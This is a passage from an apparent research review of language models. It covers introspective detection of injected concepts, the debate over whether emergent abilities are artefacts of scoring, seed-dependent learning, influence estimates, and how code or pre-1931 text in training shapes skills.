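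The models judged the sentences well both by the probabilities they assigned and when asked directly, so they weren't confused by the questions. But the two methods often gave different answers for the same pair of sentences. When asked about grammar, a model seems to use what it has learned about grammar, much as it uses the schoolbook account of addition. The objection about similarity also applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which compared models from different families.

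Song's result concerns knowledge of language, so a model might still notice a larger disturbance to its internal state. Lindsey also ran the injection test on several base models, and none did better than chance. They often claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found the stage of training at which this changes. The base version of Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42.3 per cent of trials without. The researchers then tested OLMo 3.1, whose developers published a copy of the model after every stage. They measured

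net detection = P(reports an injection | injection) − P(reports an injection | no injection)

After instruction tuning, the model's net detection was −11.5 percentage points, meaning it raised more false alarms than correct ones. Net detection rose to +9.8 points after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

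The model seems to learn detection from comparing good and bad replies. Net detection stayed negative when the researchers trained the model only on the better replies, but rose to +8.4 when they applied preference training directly to the base model, skipping instruction tuning. Leaving out replies on any one topic made little difference. It is still unclear why choosing between ordinary replies should help a model notice tampering with its own network.

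Nobody designed preference training to teach models to detect injected concepts, so this ability is untrained in the same sense as translation or arithmetic. But unlike those abilities, it doesn't seem to come from next-token prediction. Macar and colleagues traced detection to a particular set of features in the tuned Gemma model and did not find the same mechanism in the base version.

Later training can also hide the ability. Developers often teach assistants to deny having thoughts or inner states. When Macar and colleagues disabled the pattern of activity behind refusals in Gemma, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while the false-alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that signs of detection can appear in a network's middle layers and fade before the output. It suggests that training on human feedback may have taught models not to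 claim unusual abilities, or that such claims may be rare in the pre-training text, but it tests neither explanation.

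## 2022–2026: Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Writing out the reasoning made the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM slightly worse at school mathematics but helped the largest version solve three times as many problems. In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected dozens of such emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones don't, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

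The paper mostly measures scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Accuracy typically stays flat at first as compute increases, then rises. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

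| Ability | Models tested | Size at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers with a scratchpad | LaMDA | 40 million parameters |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Benefiting from instruction tuning on unfamiliar tasks | FLAN | 68 billion |
| Benefiting from chain of thought in mathematics | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Answering exam questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
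| Telling whether two sentences use a word in the same sense | PaLM | 540 billion |

Instruction tuning and chain of thought are on the list because they didn't help small models. GPT-3's developers had suspected that the task in the last row needed a different network design, but PaLM can do it and processes text from left to right, as GPT-3 does.

Wei and Tay (2022) argued in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that if models gain abilities that nobody trained for or predicted, researchers may not know everything current models can do, and larger models may have more unexpected abilities.

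The model size at which an ability appears can vary. BIG-Bench contains more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. On 14 of them, GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to chance, while a smaller PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better. This may be because PaLM's training text contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, but nobody retrained the models to check.

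### All-or-nothing scores

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has a 20-token answer, scored 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the 20th power, the same arithmetic that makes long instructions hard to follow.

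| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The models would appear to improve steadily from first to last if scored by the number of wrong tokens, but hardly at all and then suddenly if scored by the number of perfect answers.

Per-token accuracy depends directly on the loss, because a token's loss is −ln p. For an answer of L tokens,

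chance of a perfect answer ≈ e^(−L × loss per token)

so a loss that falls smoothly as models grow can still produce a sharp bend in the score, and longer answers make the bend sharper.

Small tests make abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model with a 1.2 per cent chance of answering each question perfectly will score zero on a 50-question test more than half the time, and will look as if it can't do the task. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that small models improve consistently, but by amounts too small for ordinary tests to detect.

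Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, using products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped at the largest model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, performance improved fairly smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score.

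They also looked at published BIG-Bench results. Two scoring methods accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had identified by hand. One requires an exact match. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. That percentage is hard to interpret by itself because both methods are very common.

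A more direct check used LaMDA, whose BIG-Bench outputs were public. On the tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped, its Brier scores improved smoothly. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gives the right answer. If that probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55 as the model grows, the Brier score falls only from 0.30 to 0.20, while the multiple-choice score goes from 0 to 1.

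Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly.

BIG-Bench also has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten model families. That gives almost 90,000 combinations in which a jump could appear (Schaeffer and colleagues say about a million), so a few would probably turn up by chance. But they also said that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that they had explained only some of the reported ones.

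### Replies to the metric argument

The 2022 paper had anticipated part of this. It found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss on the right answers improved while their scores were still flat. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some jumps disappear when the scoring gives partial credit, but thought they still mattered, because a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than −2.591 even though it is closer.

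Wei also pointed to jumps that remained under finer-grained measures. When models had to convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve had a large kink. Some BIG-Bench scores that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as the all-or-nothing score. On other tasks, performance got worse over several model sizes and then rose sharply. Multiplying per-token accuracies can't produce this pattern if they rise steadily.

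The practical disagreement is about whether researchers can use a smooth score to predict when the all-or-nothing score will rise. That would be very useful, but Wei had seen no good evidence that they could. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the metric argument doesn't explain how to predict which score will jump or when.

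Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also create a flat stretch in the curve. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and later rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and then improved steadily. These opposite changes initially cancelled out, so the overall score hardly changed until performance on both groups was improving.

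### Removing the examples from the prompt

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) questioned what the 2022 results had measured. Most came from few-shot prompts, so a model might have scored well because it had picked up the task from the examples in the prompt. They tested base models without examples to see what the models could do unaided.

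The researchers used 20 models from the GPT, T5, Falcon and LLaMA families, with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters. Earlier work had called 14 of the 22 tasks emergent in GPT-3. They rewrote the prompts to suit models without instruction tuning, accepted answers with the right meaning even if the wording differed, and read 50 outputs per task to check that the scoring wasn't missing correct answers.

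For the largest base model, GPT-3, only two tasks clearly met the definition of emergence, one on the grammar of nonsense words and the other on facts about Hindu mythology. Two more tasks met it by less than five percentage points. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent emergent abilities came from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language, and that none of them showed reasoning.

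This conclusion is easy to overstate, because a task could fail to count as emergent for either of two reasons. On nine of the 22 tasks, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. On another nine, including questions about social situations and about how physical objects behave, it beat guessing, but smaller models' results had made this predictable. GPT-3 therefore had some ability on the second nine with no examples and no tuning, and that ability had developed gradually as models grew.

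A failure without examples is also ambiguous, because even a rewritten prompt may not have drawn out an ability that GPT-3 had.

Lu and colleagues also suggested that instruction tuning works by "implicit in-context learning", in which the model learns to convert an instruction into something like a set of examples, then applies the same mechanism it uses for few-shot prompts. They compared GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, with Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million. GPT-J was given examples, while Flan-T5-large was given only instructions. On 16 of the 21 tasks, either both models clearly beat guessing or neither did.

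The overlap fits the theory, but it would also occur if some tasks were easier than others for any model. Lu and colleagues left the mechanism to future work. The later response-tuning experiments are hard to reconcile with the theory, because the tuning data contained no instructions to convert.

The argument also does not explain how next-token training produced in-context learning, even if in-context learning accounts for the other abilities. Nobody set it as a goal when training GPT-3, and it improves with size. The researchers also claimed that their findings would hold for more complex models regardless of scale, which is a lot to infer from base models no larger than the GPT-3 of 2020.

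### The same practice for every model

A model can learn the answer to an exam question and still get it wrong because it has had little training in replying with a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much this matters. They define "training on the test task" as any training that uses knowledge of what the tests will require, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the pre-training text. Unlike ordinary contamination, it doesn't require training on the test questions themselves.

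"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Around that time, developers began to mention instruction data and question-and-answer formats in their pre-training recipes.

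The researchers then trained every model further on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, most likely because the newer ones had already trained on similar material. The gap shrank to half a percentage point on both tests.

To see what this did to emergence, they took only the older models and fitted a curve with a flat part and a rising part:

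accuracy = guessing level + α × max(0, log C − c)

Here C is the training compute, α is the slope and c marks where the curve leaves the guessing level. Without practice, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the Pythia model with 410 million parameters. A straight line with no flat part explained 63 per cent of the variation in accuracy before the practice and 95 per cent afterwards.

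Switching to the Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU, so the choice of metric can't explain it. Accuracy rose more smoothly when the researchers stopped listing the options and instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. The newer models also lost their advantage. Much of the sudden improvement on MMLU therefore came from handling the format of the questions, and the knowledge had been building up for some time.

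The mathematics results are harder to interpret. They also showed progress starting at smaller scales, but 600,000 problems with worked solutions could teach a small model a fair amount of mathematics. The models may have learned some of the measured ability from those problems rather than already having it.

### A threshold in the loss

Parameter counts are a poor measure of how much a model has learned, since a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on MMLU, although it was trained with less compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared models by their pre-training loss.

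Researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, so a small model could match a larger one if it was trained enough to reach the same loss.

On eight of the tasks, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of Chinese exams), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 11 per cent.

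Du and colleagues checked whether smoother scores would remove the threshold on the two sets of exams. The probability of the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they explain why this can mislead. With four options, the score adds up the squared errors for all of them, so a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores

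0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

If the right answers were spread evenly across four options, a model that always gave option A a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 would have an average Brier score of 1.02, where lower is better. Learning not to favour A would improve its score to 0.75, even if it didn't know any of the answers. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, so a smooth curve can come from progress on something other than the task.

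Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with a higher loss and present in models with a lower one. This explains how thresholds in size can arise. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss falls with the number of parameters N as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are constants found by experiment. If an ability needs the loss to fall below η, the model needs at least

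N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. Training on more text lowers the loss at every size, so a smaller model can then cross the threshold.

The 2.2 figure applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. The study doesn't explain why the threshold exists. Unfamiliarity with the format can't be the entire reason, since one of the reading tests had almost the same multiple-choice format as MMLU and improved steadily throughout. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tasks are just harder.

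### Identical runs with different outcomes

Nearly all the curves described so far come from one training run per model size. A number called the seed sets a run's random initial parameters and the random order of its training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated runs with different seeds and found that the seed could determine whether a model acquired an ability.

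Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks had found a method that worked for longer numbers, others failed almost completely, and few were in between. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

As an invented example, suppose the chance that a trained model has an ability is 10 per cent at the smallest of four sizes, then 30, 60 and 90 per cent. If a laboratory trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which would suggest that the ability appears at the third size. Another laboratory might see it appear at the second. The differences between each laboratory's models would be real, but the size at which the ability seemed to appear would depend partly on luck.

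There was also a real minimum depth. Single-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. With eight attention heads per layer, the first successes came at three layers, but most runs succeeded only in considerably deeper networks.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss. This counts against the view that all jumps come from how answers are scored, and against the idea that size alone determines whether a model can learn something.

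Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values, using 80 different seeds. They then continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near zero on MMLU because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. This test is much weaker than repeating all of pre-training, and the sudden change was again largely in whether models answered in the required format.

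### What changes at the moment of success

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside ordinary language models. They used Pythia base models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size and copies saved throughout each run.

In one test, the prompt contained a sequence of numbers ending in 9 and then repeated the sequence up to 8, so the next token should be 9. Some of the smallest models never learned this. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

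The researchers compared the copies from just before and just after the jump. They recorded which parts of the prompt each attention head in the later copy attended to, then forced up to 16 heads in the earlier copy to attend to the same parts, leaving everything else unchanged. This produced most of the missing ability. The heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, the combination that makes up an induction head. The same intervention worked on three other tasks, including identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

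The experiment shows that the last thing the models had to learn was where to look, but the rest of the network may have become ready only shortly before, since the saved copies were at most 1,000 training steps apart. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the tasks were very simple.

An artificial task suggests why such learning might be abrupt. The researchers gave networks a row of 16 ones and zeros and trained them to predict a second row. Each entry in the second row depended on whether the number of ones among three particular entries in the first was odd or even. A network that has identified only two of the three predicts no better than one that has identified none, because the third can still make the total odd or even. Training therefore has little to build on. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped as the network learned to predict one entry after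 another. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the right entries, it learned the task almost at once.

### Many small steps under a smooth curve

If individual abilities arrive abruptly, it may seem odd that the overall loss falls so smoothly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, fell during a short part of the training and then levelled off. They described this with an S-shaped curve:

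loss at time t ≈ final loss + drop × (1 − σ(λ(t − τ)))

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, τ is the time at which the model learns the token, and λ sets how quickly the change happens.

Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later. When Wang and colleagues added up the separate drops, the total closely matched the smooth decline of the average loss. They also used the learning times to give more weight to texts whose tokens the model was about to learn, which made the loss fall 11 per cent faster.

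A smooth average loss is therefore not evidence that a model learns everything gradually. But a short drop in the loss on one token is a much smaller change than learning to add or translate, and the study doesn't show how many such drops an ability requires.

Wang and colleagues found that models learned a given token at a similar time in runs with different seeds, while Baherwani and colleagues found that learning times varied widely. These results may be compatible, because Zhao and colleagues saw the most variation in networks barely large enough for the task, and Wang's models were probably well above that size for most ordinary tokens. The comparison across seeds in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* also relies on selected examples from three runs, so it doesn't rule out exceptions.

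### Which claims about suddenness hold up

Scores on tests that require a complete answer can rise sharply with model size, and the scores of smaller models often don't predict the rise. This is a problem for anyone deciding whether a model is useful or dangerous, regardless of how the loss changed. Most of the curves from 2022 are weak evidence that the models themselves changed abruptly, because the scoring method, the question format and the use of single training runs can all produce the same shape. The claim that an ability appears only above a particular size is even weaker, because better data or a little training on the task can move the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

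The best evidence that abilities really can appear suddenly comes from single training runs. Small networks acquire some skills within a short period, even when measured on a continuous scale. No developer has published repeated runs of the largest models, so it is unknown whether they acquire complicated abilities in this way and at equally unpredictable times.

Whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually doesn't show whether a model was trained for it. Adding eight-digit numbers with a scratchpad is on the 2022 list of emergent abilities, yet Google's researchers had trained their models specifically to do it. Gradual improvement can also come from training, since targeted practice made MMLU scores rise earlier and more steadily.

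## 2023–2026: Which training text teaches these skills

A base model learns everything it can do from its training text, but most of that text is probably irrelevant to any one skill. A page of football results is unlikely to help a model write a Python function. Researchers can look for the useful text by searching the training data and tracing its effects, or they can change the mixture of text and retrain the model. The most drastic change is to leave out everything written after a certain date. Text written before 1930, for example, should contain no computer programs.

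### Accidental translations

GPT-2's developers found a few translated phrases in its training text, but they didn't retrain the model without them to see whether it could still translate. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) ran this kind of test for PaLM, whose developers had not deliberately trained it on translation data.

Half of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens came from social media conversations and about a quarter from web pages. A program labelled the language of each token and picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4 per cent of all passages. Researchers read 100 of the passages that mixed English and French. Twenty contained translations, and another 20 had looser connections, such as an English summary of French text. In 55, the English and French were not related in either of these ways. Some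 of these only cited a French title, and others were unrelated texts from the same web page. The program had picked out the other five by mistake.

To count the translations, the researchers used a separate network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and produces similar lists for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. By matching these lists, they found more than 30 million translated pairs, with thousands even for the rarest languages. To check the pairs' quality, they trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

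The pairs also showed how people label translations. Many of the pages used a language's native name, such as "Français:", while researchers usually prompted PaLM with the English name, "French:". Switching to native names improved PaLM's translations from English by about 14 points on a 100-point scale when the prompt had no examples. PaLM had often replied in the wrong language, and the new label mostly fixed that. With five examples in the prompt, the label made no difference.

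Finally, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM from scratch, removing more of the foreign-language text each time and replacing it with other text so that every model trained on the same amount. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Italian and Spanish into English with no examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
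|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translated pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No text that mixes languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing half a per cent of the training text cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model lost much less. Even after the researchers had removed all the foreign-language text they could find, it could still translate, but only for languages that use the Latin alphabet. Some foreign text must have slipped past the language detector, and French shares many words with English. The larger model was apparently better at using these weak clues. Nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size, so we don't know how much PaLM relied on the 30 million pairs.

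### How to estimate a document's influence

Translations are easy to search for because we know what they look like, but it is much harder to guess which pages help a model solve an equation. Influence estimates avoid this guesswork by scoring every document on how much more likely the model's answer would be if that document had counted for slightly more in training.

The exact way to find out is to train the model with and without the document, which is hopeless for millions of documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It uses the formula

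influence = −g × H⁻¹ × d

Here d is the gradient of the loss on the document, meaning how much the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly on its own, and g is the gradient of the log probability of the answer. H is the curvature of the loss on the whole training text, or roughly how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

Suppose a model has a single parameter. Raising it lowers the loss on the document (d = −2) and makes the answer more likely (g = 3), and H is 4. Giving the document more weight would raise the parameter at a rate of 2/4 = 0.5, so the influence is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A positive number means the document makes the answer more likely. If g were −3, the same document would have an influence of −1.5.

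For a model with 7 billion parameters, H is a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. This is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it by assuming, among other things, that the network's layers don't interact.

### Methods instead of answers

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used these estimates to compare how models recall facts with how they do simple mathematics. The study covered two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents from the pre-training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved calculating expressions like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of the line through two points, or solving an equation for x.

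For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's questions, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They did find steps of the solution in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the result wasn't due to answers missing from the sample.

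The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. Pages that explained the method in code or formulas were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function containing the step m = (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Most factual questions did not show this overlap, and neither did most control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no calculation. Part of the overlap, however, came from the way the models laid out their steps.

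This is good evidence that the models were not looking up memorised sums. It also suggests why code might help with mathematics. Text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes a popular one for programmers, was ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the whole sample. But it was also heavily over-represented among the documents that made correct reasoning less likely, and nobody knows which features of code help and which hinder.

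Ruis and colleagues discuss an important gap in their study. Their sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, was a small part of the pre-training text and may have missed the most influential documents. If so, the models could still be relying on a few rare pages that contain the answers. The researchers think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, which seems right, but it would be a more serious worry for harder problems. They also left the attention heads out of the calculation, although attention is central to the standard account of how models learn from a prompt.

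The method may also be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence estimates on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame the approximations in part, but their more basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters need not lead to a matching change in its behaviour. To check that their own estimates picked out useful text, Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents and trained again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. However, they did this with fine-tuning data, and nobody has done it for the pre-training documents that the main results concern.

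Grosse and colleagues also report that a document's influence drops almost to zero if its key phrases come in the opposite order from those in the prompt and answer. A page that names an inventor and then the invention might therefore have little influence on the answer to a question that names the invention first. What models learn from a document seems to be tied quite closely to the order of its phrases.

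### More code or less

By 2022, some researchers suspected that language models had learned to reason from code. The later versions of GPT-3, which were better at step-by-step reasoning, had trained on more code. But those versions differed from the earlier ones in many other ways, and OpenAI had not published the details.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran a proper experiment. They trained models with 374 million parameters from scratch on mixtures of English web pages and code from GitHub, with five training runs for each mixture. In one set of mixtures the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code rose from 0 to 90 per cent. More code then meant less English, which could do harm by itself. In another set, the researchers therefore kept all 132 billion tokens of English and added code on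 top. If m is the share of code, the total is

total = English / (1 − m)

so a mixture that is half code has 264 billion tokens. They also trained models on the same totals with English alone, because more text of any kind usually helps.

Some tests required answers in a strict format. In one, the model had to turn "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical notation that records who ate and what they ate. The researchers fine-tuned the models on this task, then tested them on new combinations. For example, a model that had only seen sentences in which something happens to the hedgehog was tested on one in which the hedgehog does something. More code in pre-training improved results on these tests and on arithmetic, but it could make models worse at tasks that depend on grammar or word forms, and at questions about the real world.

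Results from later studies are also mixed. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from many existing models and estimated that reasoning in ordinary language is best when code makes up 15 to 25 per cent of the training text. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared shares of 25, 35 and 45 per cent. In models with 1 billion parameters, scores on two tests of physical common sense fell as the share of code rose, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77. This is plausible, since programs don't describe how everyday objects behave. Scores on three other tests, including one about social situations, tended to rise, but the correlations were weaker, at 0.24 to 0.51. The paper warns that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

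Training on code helps with some kinds of reasoning, but it is unlikely to be the main source of reasoning ability. Only 5 per cent of PaLM's training text was source code, yet the model solved more than half of a set of school mathematics problems when given eight worked examples.

Extra training examples of a task don't always help with that task. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) held 70 per cent of the pre-training text fixed and varied the other 30 per cent. Examples of a task had a detectable effect on that same task for only 14 of the 27 tasks tested. The kinds of task that were easiest to teach were not the ones that helped most with writing code.

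### Facts and ways of using them

If models learn methods from some pages and facts from others, they should do best when trained on both kinds. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) tested this with artificial text about people and their relationships. Some documents stated single facts, and others worked through a chain of two to four relationships to reach a final person. The training text stated every fact, but the worked chains left some out. Each test question needed at least one of the omitted facts.

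Models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of document did better on these questions than models trained on either kind alone. For longer chains, the mixture needed a larger share of plain facts. The models could evidently learn a way of reasoning from some examples and apply it to facts they had only seen stated. This fits the finding that documents about slopes help with any slope. But the relationships were artificial and very regular, so the task was much easier than reasoning from ordinary web pages.

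A model may not need meaningful text to learn part of these skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models briefly on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text, which made their later training on language, code and mathematics more effective.

Developers already use such results. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), adding text with written reasoning to a trillion-token pre-training run improved the base model's mathematics by 28.4 per cent and its coding by 9 per cent. A large, varied collection of this text helped more than a small, carefully chosen one.

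### A model of the world before 1931

Researchers can never add or remove exactly one kind of text, because web pages contain scraps of code and code files contain comments in English. Old text solves this problem for any skill that depends on something recent, such as writing Python, which did not exist in 1930.

Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, is the best-known attempt. Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States. Levine's colleagues included Alec Radford, who had led the work on the first two GPT models.

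Talkie's developers trained a second model, with the same design and the same amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Talkie did about as well as this model on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, so these skills evidently don't depend on anything special about the web. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

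Poor text quality probably explains part of the remaining gap. Publishers in 1930 had no digital files, so software had to read the text from scanned pages and made many mistakes. In the researchers' tests, a model trained on text from ordinary scanning software reached only 30 per cent of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

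### Programs from a model that had never seen one

Levine and colleagues tested pairs of old-text and web-trained models of several sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Each prompt included a few other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. The old-text models solved some of the problems, but far fewer than the web-trained ones, and they improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct programs were either single lines of code, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

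The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function called encode_shift, which replaces every letter with the one five places later in the alphabet, and the model had to write decode_shift. The central part of the encoding function is

`(ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26`

In Python, ord gives the number of a character, so subtracting the number for "a" puts the letters on a scale from 0 to 25. The function adds 5, and "% 26" makes the count start again after "z". The letter "w" is number 22, which becomes 27 and then 1, so the code writes "b". Talkie copied the whole line and changed one character:

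`(ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26`

Now "b" is number 1, which becomes −4 and then 22, so the function returns "w".

Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions, which is possible. According to the description in the prompt, the function should return the decoded text. A model can learn from old books that decoding undoes encoding and that subtraction undoes addition. It would be impressive if talkie connected these ideas with a minus sign in a language it had never seen.

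But a model that mostly copies could also solve the problem by luck. The line has only a few places where swapping a plus and a minus gives a valid program. If talkie copied the line every time and happened to make the right swap in 2 per cent of its attempts, it would have an 87 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). To tell luck from understanding, we would need to know how often the model wrote the minus sign, and whether it did so less often when the second function had a neutral name. The announcement reports neither, so the cipher is only weak evidence of understanding.

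Overall, the old-text models were close to the web-trained ones in language and numeracy but far behind in programming, so bad scanning can't be the main reason for the gap. A modern base model must get nearly all of its ability to write programs from the programs and explanations of programs in its training text. The little programming that talkie could do came from the examples in its prompt. This shows that text from before the first electronic computers can teach a model to pick up patterns from a prompt, even patterns in an unfamiliar language.

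### The same models after training on software repairs

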